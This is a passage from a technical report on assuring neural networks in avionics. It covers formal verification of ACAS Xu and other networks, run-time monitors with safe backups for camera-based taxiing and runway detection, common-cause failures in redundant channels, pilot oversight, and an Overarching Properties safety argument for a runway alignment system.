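A later version used 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and others on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear of conflict" gets a good enough score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
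| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. The network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, in two sets of conditions | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| 5. The advice is "strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
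| 7. The advice is never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

Engineers decided that the 35 counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

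Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, found a more worrying failure in a different collision avoidance network, built by Boeing. According to Cofer, it confirmed that the aircraft always turns away when another is flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

All these properties concern a single network output, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft respond. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combined bounds on a network's outputs with limits on how the aircraft can move to work out every way an encounter could end. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe under those limits. When they relaxed the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters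 and had to modify the controllers to restore the guarantee.

### Keeping part of the table

For ACAS Xu, the original table can serve as a complete specification. Damour and colleagues used this in a hybrid design in 2021. Engineers divide the possible situations into boxes and use a verifier to try to prove that the networks give only acceptable advisories throughout each box. The aircraft uses the networks in the boxes where the proof succeeds. For the remaining boxes, it carries the original table entries and looks up the advisory in them. This design settles in advance which source to use in each situation, instead of relying on a monitor to judge the network's output in flight. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) likewise presents safety nets as a "safety-by-design" solution for certifying neural networks.

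The proofs have to cover enough of the table that the remaining fallback entries fit on the aircraft. At four bytes per score, the thinned table is 2.4 GB. If the limit is 120 MB and the networks need 3 MB, the aircraft can carry about 5% of the table. Julian and colleagues' single network disagreed with the table in 6–10% of the situations where the table advises a turn. Whether the fallback entries fit therefore depends on how common those situations are and how strictly the engineers define "acceptable".

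Some tolerance is unavoidable because the table's advice changes abruptly between entries, and a network's advice will almost never change at exactly the same point. The engineers can accept either advisory near such a boundary. The stricter they are, the more closely the hybrid will follow the table, even where the network would have done better.

### ForMuLA and the worn bearing

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in a joint project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), and published the results in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the test case, a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground, rather than pilots, act on the estimate.

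Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned requirements for this estimator into mathematical properties. One property, stability, requires that a small change in the sensor readings cause only a small change in the estimate. Another, monotonicity, requires, for example, that the estimated life not rise when an indicator of wear gets steadily worse. Collins also published "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the inputs are within given ranges.

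Checking stability over all possible readings was too hard, so Kirov and colleagues checked it around the points in their test dataset. They used bounds to prove properties and simulation to look for counterexamples. They left open how much they might miss by checking only around those points.

EASA concluded that formal methods could provide evidence that a model meets learning assurance objectives for stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Statistical methods helped assess data quality. The project did not recommend a particular tool, and EASA warned that the tools needed further development to handle larger models.

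### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The tools have improved much since then. Researchers compare them each year at the VNN-COMP competition, where every tool gets the same problems and equally expensive computers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

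The table gives the best result on several tasks that are relevant to aviation or show how far the tools can scale.

| Task | Inputs to the network | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, ten properties | 5 | All 186 problems solved: 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| Collins bearing estimator | 400–800 | All 62 solved: 45 proofs, 17 counterexamples |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 4, with an image generator attached | All 60 solved: 59 proofs, 1 counterexample |
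| Small object detector | 8,112 | 66 of 72 proved, the rest unsolved |
| Road-sign recognition | 2,700–12,000 | 36 counterexamples in 45 problems, no proofs |
| Photograph classifier with 138 million weights | 150,528 | All 18 proved |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Reluplex had needed almost three hours per network for property 1 and had timed out on property 7.

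Much of the improvement comes from bounds that keep track of how neurons depend on the input. In the two-neuron example, the graph of a lies on or below the straight line (x + 1)/2 when x is between −1 and 1. Similarly, b never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, which proves the requirement without splitting any neurons. The leading tools calculate bounds like this on graphics chips and split neurons only when the lines are too loose.

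*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that formal verification becomes intractable above a few thousand neurons. That limit no longer holds in general, since α,β-CROWN handled the photograph classifier, which exceeds it. But size is only one source of difficulty. Some of the classifier problems let only one pixel change, which makes the set of inputs small and much easier to check. No tool could prove anything about the road-sign networks, even though they were far smaller.

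The same paper objects that verifiers need full access to a model's weights. An aircraft manufacturer has that access if it trains its own network, but if it buys one, the supplier would have to share the weights or run the proofs itself.

### Writing down a property of an image

A verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs. An engineer can easily specify every picture that differs from a given one by at most one brightness step per pixel, but most of those pictures only add faint noise that a camera would never produce. The set leaves out wet tarmac and reflections, which are as hard to put into a formula as the runway itself.

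One answer is to describe the camera's movement and calculate which pixel values can result. VNN-COMP includes a set of such problems for indoor robots, and the best tools proved 93 of the 100. But the permitted movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. An airliner on approach flies that far in less than a millionth of a second, so covering a whole approach would take an enormous number of proofs.

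The taxiing example in the table uses a second network, called a generator, to generate the camera images. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the steering network as a single network with four inputs, so engineers can state requirements in terms of the aircraft's position. The proof covers only images the generator can generate, so it does not cover snow if the generator cannot generate snow. Engineers also need to check the generator's realism as they would a simulator's.

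### Robust but wrong

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same when each number in that input changes by no more than a chosen amount, δ. Katz and colleagues tested this at five points in one ACAS Xu network. At one point, changes of up to 0.05 could alter the network's advisory, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. Larger values of δ took much longer to check. At another point, the proof took six seconds for a δ of 0.01 and four hours for a δ of 0.1.

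A network can be locally robust and still give wrong answers. A network that always advises a strong left turn is perfectly robust, and so is one that consistently mistakes a taxiway for a runway. Proofs around individual test points also leave the inputs between those regions unverified.

Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a Collins method that addresses both problems. It divides the input space into regions and proves a limit on the error in each. The cruise-level adviser shows how such an argument can work. For any input in a region,

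error ≤ error at the centre + largest change in the network's answer + largest change in the right answer

Suppose the adviser is off by 200 feet at the centre of a region. A verifier proves that its suggestion changes by at most 300 feet between the centre and any other point in the region, and engineers show that the right answer changes by at most 400 feet. The error then cannot exceed 900 feet in that region. If such regions cover the whole operational design domain, the engineers have an error limit for every valid input without assuming anything about how often each input occurs.

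The method, like the FAA's six characteristics, suits functions with few inputs and a known right answer, such as the cruise-level adviser and ACAS Xu, but not a camera-based runway detector. Cofer therefore considers formal methods suitable for small networks with a few numerical inputs, even at level A, but expects vision networks to remain a problem at the highest levels. For small networks, he goes further than the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324, which covers systems only up to level C.

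### When the computer rounds

The proof that y never exceeds 1 assumes exact arithmetic. An aircraft computer rounds numbers, so an output of exactly 1 might come out as 1.0000001, and two nearly equal ACAS Xu scores might switch order.

Engineers can allow for rounding error with a margin. If rounding never changes y by more than 0.001, the proof guarantees that the aircraft's output stays at or below 1.001, which meets a requirement of 1.01. For ACAS Xu, they would prove that the best score differs from the next best by more than twice the largest rounding error. The limit on rounding must hold for every input, so checking that outputs match on a set of test samples, as the helicopter team did, would not prove it.

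Verifiers round their own calculations too. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated rounding error in Reluplex and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a valid proof. Some newer tools include rounding error in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Rounding also affected the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell slightly outside the stated limits, so two tools could both be marked correct when one proved a property and the other "disproved" it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required inputs to satisfy the limits exactly and calculated every output with the same version of one program. They note that a borderline counterexample might still fail on a different computer.

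Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples. Even the winner returned one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect. Researchers are therefore developing verifiers that write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require this eventually. An aircraft developer could then qualify the small checking program under DO-330 instead of the large and frequently changing verifier.

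## Catching wrong outputs in flight

Tests cannot show that a camera network is reliable enough for the most critical functions, and verifiers cannot yet prove much about it. A designer may still be able to use the network if something else on the aircraft catches its wrong outputs before they do harm. In the ACAS Xu hybrid, engineers decide before flight where the system will use the networks and where it will use the table. Run-time assurance leaves that decision until the flight, when a trusted monitor checks a less trusted function and switches to a safe backup if the function goes wrong.

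Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea, in their paper *ASTM F3269*, to the simplex architecture, a 1998 proposal in which a simple, well-verified controller protects a complicated one that performs better. They were revising F3269, ASTM International's standard on the subject. ASTM developed the revised edition, *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), for unmanned aircraft, but says it may also suit some aspects of crewed aircraft.

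### From steering command to safe stop

Consider an aircraft that taxis by camera. A network estimates from the pictures how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. With run-time assurance, the system works as follows:

1. The network and its controller, which F3269 calls the complex function, produce a steering command.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data for consistency and passes on only what the monitor can rely on.
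3. The safety monitor estimates where the aircraft is and where it is heading, and compares the result with limits that the designers have set.
4. If the aircraft crosses a limit, the monitor commands a switch to disconnect the network's steering and connect a recovery function.
5. The recovery function brings the aircraft to a safe state. On a runway, it can simply brake to a halt.
6. Once conditions are normal again, the monitor may return control to the network. Designers have to prevent control from flipping rapidly back and forth.

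Designers need two limits. The aircraft must never pass the outer one, and passing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The inner one triggers the switch early enough for the recovery to work.

Suppose the wheels stay on the tarmac as long as the aircraft is within 15 metres of the centreline. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second and pointing 6 degrees off course drifts sideways by about a metre every second. If the monitor and switch take one second to react, and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, it drifts about 3.7 metres before it stops. The monitor therefore has to trigger by the time the aircraft is 11.3 metres from the centreline. If the monitor's position estimate may be off by 3 metres, that limit shrinks to 8.3 metres. A less accurate monitor therefore interrupts the network more often, even when the network is right.

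### What the designer can claim

Under F3269, the monitor, switch, input manager and recovery function must meet the assurance level of the function the network performs. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a level A function, where all these parts must meet level A. The network itself may then be software that nobody could certify by conventional means. The designer claims only that the aircraft stays within safe limits, even when the network's output is wrong.

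With a monitor and backup in place, engineers must show that the monitor detects every dangerous deviation in time, that the backup works from any state in which the switch might hand over control, and that bad data from the network cannot corrupt the monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a coverage check in which engineers list the conditions where the network is meant to operate. Each condition needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers have to develop it or prohibit operation in that condition.

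The monitor need not be perfect, but the numbers are demanding. Suppose safety engineers class leaving the runway at speed as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and the network would steer off the runway once in 100 hours. The monitor and backup may then fail at most once in every 100,000 times that the aircraft needs them:

10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

Developers could also improve the network after certification without repeating the whole approval, which ASTM lists among the benefits. That would ease the slow recertification that Luettig and colleagues complain about. But someone still has to check whether each update makes dangerous errors more frequent, because if a retrained network made them ten times as often, the monitor would have to be ten times as dependable to meet the same limit.

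In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) raises the main difficulty, which is whether engineers can define a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because a satellite receiver also gives the aircraft's position and stopping is usually safe. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so its backup has to be another way of flying, such as breaking off the landing and climbing away (a go-around).

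### A taxiing network trained only on mornings

Boeing's experiments showed why a taxiing network needs its outputs checked in flight. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search automatically for conditions in which an experimental Boeing system would fail. Some of the conditions they found took the aircraft far from the centreline or off the runway. Retraining with the help of these cases removed several of the failures, but not all.

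Collins Aerospace added run-time assurance to Boeing's Deep Taxi platform in the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota were its partners. The team followed the 2017 edition of F3269 and used three monitors to estimate the distance from the centreline:

- The satellite monitor adds up velocity measurements over time. It was the preferred source, but its error accumulates. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second would grow to 3 metres in a minute.
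- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over when the satellite signal was missing or less accurate, and it also corrected the satellite monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements and served as the last resort. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put it 18 metres out after a minute.

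A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data. The system used this check to decide when the network could resume control after an intervention.

A selector chose the position estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, together with a proof that the programs met those specifications. The team included the slow command because an aircraft stopped on a runway endangers other traffic. In the hypothetical taxiing case, halving the speed cuts the sideways drift before stopping from 3.7 metres to 1.2 metres. Slowing down also allows more time for the network's output to become correct again and for the monitors' confidence to increase.

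To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One network trained only on morning pictures had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon pictures had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases.

The demonstration shows that simple monitors can contain a gross defect. It produced no failure rates, so it can't support a figure like one miss in 100,000. The monitors also depend on one another. If the vision monitor followed a line of tar instead of the painted centreline, its corrections would pass the error to the satellite monitor, and the inertial monitor could then start from the wrong position too.

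In a later demonstration, Cofer and colleagues addressed collision avoidance, where an aircraft cannot stop in flight. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each generated a route around another aircraft. The run-time system predicted the path the aircraft would fly on each route, compared both with the other aircraft's predicted path, and selected a route. The tests included a moving storm cell and a deliberately faulty network. The assessments of both routes depend on the same prediction of the other aircraft's path, so an unexpected turn by its pilot could make both wrong.

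### Recognising an unfamiliar picture

A monitor that checks position needs a second source of position data. Many camera tasks have no simple alternative to the network, so researchers have built detectors designed to recognise when a network is likely to be wrong. The best-known approach, out-of-distribution detection, flags inputs that differ from the training data.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a runway detector. They trained the detector on 6,410 computer-generated pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. They counted the detector as wrong on a picture if it missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately, or reported a runway that wasn't there. By this strict measure, it was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures.

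The operating-conditions monitor used position and attitude to check that the aircraft was inside the permitted approach. The picture monitor measured brightness, saturation, the number of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejected any picture with an extreme value compared with the training set. The network monitor rejected a picture when the values in the detector's last internal layer fell outside the ranges recorded during correct detections.

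The percentages below follow from their results.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate on accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Picture | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all pictures to do it, and outputs for the pictures they accepted were only slightly more reliable than outputs without monitoring. The picture monitor did hardly better than chance. It rejected 19% of the pictures and caught 20% of the errors, while rejecting 19% at random would catch 19% on average.

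The comparison slightly understates the operating-conditions monitor's performance, because some test images were outside the permitted approach and rejecting them was correct even when the network found the runway.

The picture monitor caught a much larger share of errors when Dario and colleagues added noise or artificial fog to the pictures. With moderate noise, the detector was wrong 60% of the time, and the monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every picture. In heavy fog, it caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the correct outputs. With a moderate frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of the pictures, and the monitor missed 85% of those errors.

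A network can correctly handle an unfamiliar picture, such as a foggy one, and fail on a clear picture that looks just like its training data. Dario and colleagues conclude that existing monitors reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

### When the alarm is the hazard

A false alarm disconnects a function that was working. If the function was guiding a landing, the crew may have to go around unnecessarily, which adds to their workload and to traffic around the airport. The safety assessment therefore has to treat needless disconnection as a separate failure condition.

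Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms if real errors are rare. Suppose a landing network makes one dangerous error in 10,000 approaches, and its monitor catches 99% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of good approaches. That is far better than anything in the runway experiment. Over 10,000 approaches, crews would still get about 100 false alarms and one real one. An airline flying 400 such approaches a day would have about four false alarms a day.

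The 2017 edition of F3269 warned manufacturers that false triggers undermine users' confidence. It also said that repeated use of the backup during one flight could mean the complex function was not working properly. Raising the monitor's threshold to reduce false triggers would let more errors through, as with the no-entry filter, so designers need to give the monitor better information.

Valentin and colleagues use geometry to catch wrong outputs, adapting a check that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite. Their network locates the four corners of the runway in a picture, which gives eight coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so there are two more coordinates than needed to solve for them. The system finds the position and orientation that best fit all four corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and measures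 how far these points are from the ones the network located. It rejects the picture if the difference is too large given the network's predicted uncertainty.

For one picture, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, which gave the runway a shape that no real aircraft position could produce. When the team introduced the same mistake into the other validation pictures, the disagreement was clearly larger than in normal cases.

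The check depends on a realistic uncertainty estimate. If the network underestimates its errors, the system mistakes ordinary inaccuracies for faults and raises too many alarms. The team's network was slightly overconfident, and they suggested increasing its predicted uncertainty by about 20%. The geometric check also cannot detect an error when the network shifts all four corners consistently, because a wrong aircraft position will then fit them perfectly.

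### Three networks, one blind spot

Aircraft designers often use three channels and let two outvote the third. If each channel is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong together is

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

With p at 10⁻³, this is about 3 in a million, a more than 300-fold improvement on one channel. Now suppose a share s of each channel's errors comes from a cause that affects all three. The probability becomes roughly

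P ≈ sp + 3[(1 − s)p]²

If a tenth of the errors are common to all channels, the first term alone is 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and the total is about the same. The vote is then 34 times less effective than the simple calculation implies.

| Share of errors in common | Majority of three channels wrong | Majority of five channels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 13 in a million | 10 in a million |
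| 10% | 102 in a million | 100 in a million |
| All | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |

Two extra channels help enormously if errors are independent, but hardly at all if a tenth of them are shared. The calculation assumes that two wrong channels always outvote the right one. In practice, they will sometimes give different wrong answers, and a voter that receives three different answers can at least raise an alarm. If two networks make the same mistake, their answers will match and outvote the correct one.

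Three networks trained from different random weights will differ, but they can still make the same mistakes if they learn from the same data. If no training picture shows a runway under snow, none of the networks is trained to recognize one. If the labels put every runway corner a few pixels too far left, all three will learn to do the same. Three detectors trained only on X-Plane pictures, like the one that Bougacha and colleagues tested, would probably fail together on pictures from other sources.

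Separate cameras, as in GE's three-camera design for runway alignment, protect against a dirty lens or a broken sensor, but they still point at the same runway in the same weather. Different training data and a different kind of sensor, such as the satellite monitor in the taxiing demonstration, would remove more of the common causes of failure.

Developers can measure how much two networks' errors overlap. Suppose each network is wrong on 1 in 1,000 pictures, and testers try both on 100,000 independent pictures. Each will get about 100 wrong. The expected number of pictures that both get wrong is 0.1 if their errors are independent, but about ten if a tenth of the errors are shared, so the test would easily expose a large overlap. To confirm that the networks fail together on fewer than 3 pictures in a million, testers would need a million independent pictures without a joint error, and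 the result would apply only to the conditions in the test set.

### What pilots need to know, and when

Pilots are a different kind of channel because they have their own eyes, instruments and training, and can recognise situations the designers never considered. F3269 allows a human to act as the recovery function. One of its examples is a machine-learning autopilot with two layers of protection. The first is a conventional backup that takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre. The second is the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the controls.

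To do this job, pilots have to know what the system is for and when not to rely on it. EASA wants them to have information on a system's intended function, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail that suits the situation. A camera landing system might provide it like this:

| When | What the crew needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Limits and typical mistakes | The system is for clear daylight and may confuse parallel runways |
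| Before the approach | Whether today's conditions are within the limits | The low sun will be directly ahead |
| During the approach | An output that they can check | An outline of the detected runway over the camera picture |
| When something goes wrong | What they have lost and what to do next | "Camera guidance lost, go around" |
| After the flight | A record for engineers and investigators | Stored pictures, outputs and alerts |

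A good explanation in flight is one the pilot can check against something else. If the system mistakes a taxiway for the runway and outlines it, a pilot who can see the runway can see the error. The pilot can't check a confidence score of 0.93 this way, and wouldn't have time to read a detailed account of which pixels influenced the network.

Pilots have more time to check the cruise-level adviser. It could show the aircraft weight and winds it used, and a pilot who knows the forecast has changed could reject its suggestion. Developers are already building cockpit aids for these slower decisions. Ryan describes one from Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty. Kairós says the aid's reasoning will be traceable and the pilot will still make the decisions.

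### Time to take over

An override is useful only if the pilot has time to use it. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second on a 3-degree slope descends about 3.7 metres every second. It reaches the runway in 16 seconds from a height of 60 metres and in four seconds from 15 metres. If the pilot takes three seconds to notice a problem and react, as Pai assumed in the taxiing example, an error at 15 metres leaves one second to correct the flight path.

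The pilot should therefore have to pass the same coverage check as any other backup. For each point in the approach, the designers have to ask whether the pilot could detect the error and still recover. Where the pilot could not, the aircraft needs an automatic backup, or the crew must stop using the network before that point.

EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little. A pilot who trusts it too much stops checking and accepts a wrong output, while one who trusts it too little, perhaps because of earlier false alarms, rejects correct outputs that might have helped. Improving the network could make over-trust worse. If it errs once in ten flights, pilots get regular practice at catching its mistakes, but if it errs once in 10,000 flights, most will never see a mistake outside a simulator.

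There isn't enough evidence to estimate how often pilots would catch a network's mistakes, and experiments are needed to find out. The 2026 report for the FAA, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, names interaction between humans and AI as an area that needs more research.

The experiments would take a lot of work. By the 3/n rule, researchers would need 300 independent encounters with no misses to show with 95% confidence that pilots catch at least 99% of a given kind of error. They also could not put many errors into one simulator session, because pilots who have just seen three mistakes will be watching for a fourth, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary day.

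### Does a human in the loop justify a lower assurance level?

The crew can sometimes catch a wrong output, and safety engineers already consider the crew when they assign a severity class. In the examples of the no-entry warning and the cruise-level adviser, the pilots have their own information and can do the task without the system.

The argument is much weaker when the system does the task and the pilot supervises. Neighbouring severity classes differ by a factor of 100 in allowed probability. If a designer treats an error as major because a pilot is watching, but the error would be hazardous if uncaught, the pilot must catch at least 99 in 100 to keep the hazardous outcome within its limit. If the uncaught error would be catastrophic, treating it as major requires the pilot to catch at least 9,999 in 10,000, and researchers would need 30,000 encounters without a miss to demonstrate that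 rate.

Those figures also hold only if the pilot is equally likely to catch an error whatever caused it. Suppose pilots miss one in 1,000 of the network's errors in clear weather but half of them in fog, when they can't see the runway either. If half of the network's errors occur in fog, pilots miss about 25% overall. Fog is a common cause of failure for the human and the network, just as it would be for two networks.

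If a pilot notices the error only because of a warning, the warning system is acting as the monitor, and by the logic of F3269 it needs the full assurance level of the function. Moving the burden of proof from the network to the warning system may be worthwhile, but the designer still has to meet it.

EASA holds that simply placing a human in the loop "is not enough", and asks whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi argues that a person can be formally responsible for a decision without having the time, information or technical means to control its outcome. Assigning responsibility to a pilot in that position would not make the aircraft safer.

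A lower level is therefore reasonable if the crew can detect the error from independent information, have time to recover, and have shown in realistic trials that they usually do. A camera system that guides the last few seconds of a landing in poor visibility fails at least the first two conditions.

### Counting on fewer pilots

Manufacturers also want to reduce the number of pilots, which would weaken the human safeguard. EASA studied two versions of the idea. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise. According to EASA's report on this concept, manufacturers proposed that the other pilot could sleep for long periods. A companion EASA report defines single-pilot operations as having only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

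AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the conclusion that, with current cockpits, a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The same was true when single-pilot operation was limited to cruise. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists fatigue, drowsiness, incapacitation and the loss of cross-checking among the obstacles.

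EASA has not permanently ruled out smaller crews. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency first wants flight decks that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. Machine learning is well suited to some of those functions. The study used current cockpits as its reference, so it does not establish whether a future system could replace the second pilot's contribution.

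The number of pilots affects how far a designer can rely on the crew to catch a network's errors. Two pilots can check each other as well as the network, while a lone pilot who is drowsy or busy may miss an error that a colleague would have caught. If a safety assessment relies on both pilots to catch these errors, the manufacturer would have to redo it before using the network on an aircraft with one pilot at the controls.

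## A worked safety argument for runway alignment

An applicant must combine test results, proofs and monitors into one case that the aircraft is safe. A structured assurance argument does this by stating a claim, such as "this component has no unacceptable effect on the aircraft", and listing the premises that together justify it. Engineers then collect evidence for each premise, and a reviewer can challenge the claim by finding a premise that is false or unsupported.

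GE developed an argument of this kind with FAA funding, and the FAA published it in July 2026. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown. It bases the argument on the Overarching Properties, three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approval.

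### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the official wording. In plainer terms:

- **Intent** means that the written requirements correctly and completely express what is wanted of the system, including what the safety assessment and the regulations demand.
- **Correctness** means that the finished product does what those requirements specify, under all foreseeable operating conditions.
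- **Innocuity** means that anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact, which is an impact that compromises the safety assessment.

In the ground spoiler example, Intent would fail if the engineers forgot to require weight on the wheels. Correctness would fail if the code checked only one landing gear leg. The leftover line of maintenance code that extends the spoilers in flight would violate Innocuity.

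The three properties generalise the aims of existing standards for software, electronics and systems. Those standards prescribe activities, and as Pham points out in *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (2023), the activities in DO-178C cannot verify that a network's weights satisfy the functional requirements. The properties apply to any technology and let the applicant choose how to demonstrate them.

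The drawback of this freedom, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), is that the properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance until somebody refines them. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) replies that the abstraction is deliberate and lists case studies that use the properties. It also says that the working group behind the properties spent most of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for judging whether a product has them, then dropped the criteria after case studies exposed their deficiencies. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) instead offers guidance on building arguments. Each applicant therefore has to work out the premises, as GE did.

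### Three cameras and a small network

The imagined system could land an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated, as happened on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. GE's study covers only the part after touchdown:

1. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway, and the camera units shrink the pictures.
2. Each camera feeds its own channel. An input filter blocks pictures that are too unlike the training data, and a neural network processes the rest. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, d, and the angle between the aircraft and the centreline, θ.
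3. The flight management system, the computer that normally guides the aircraft along its route, compares the three channels and chooses a correction.
4. The autopilot steers.

Paul and colleagues consider a version that a pilot can override (EASA Level 2) and one that nobody can (Level 3B). They assume level A for both.

They chose this system from four candidates by weighted scoring. An existing AI implementation and publishability each had a weight of 9, safety criticality had a weight of 1, and the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. The study therefore tests the argument's structure but supplies little of the evidence the argument needs.

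### From hazards to requirements

The hazard assessment begins with the aircraft's steering and works down to the network.

| Part | Failure condition | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | No usable correction reaches the autopilot |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The autopilot follows a wrong correction |
| The three channels together | Loss of correction data | No channel produces an output |
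| The three channels together | Hazardously misleading correction data | The combined outputs indicate a wrong path |
| Network | Robustness failure | Noise, tilt or stretching that the training data lacked |
| Network | Unfamiliar input | A recalibrated camera changes the pictures, so the filter blocks them |

The first four conditions are catastrophic in GE's assessment. Paul and colleagues present the list as an illustration and say that it is incomplete.

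They also had to classify the wrong outputs that any network will sometimes produce, even when it meets its accuracy requirement. They count any network behaviour that can contribute to a higher-level failure as a failure condition of the network. This settles the question that Luettig and colleagues raised about a model's permitted wrong answers. Safety engineers have to plan for those answers, whether or not they count as "errors".

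Paul and colleagues then wrote four requirements:

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Each channel | Compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing |
| Network | Compute that angle when it receives a filtered picture |
| Training data | Include every known non-adversarial variation in the input that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions |
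| Flight management system | Announce a failure to determine lateral position when all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles |

The first two requirements cover the angle but not the distance from the centreline, although the network estimates both and the aircraft needs both. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, steered a simulated taxiing aircraft with the rule

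rudder command = 0.015d + 0.008θ

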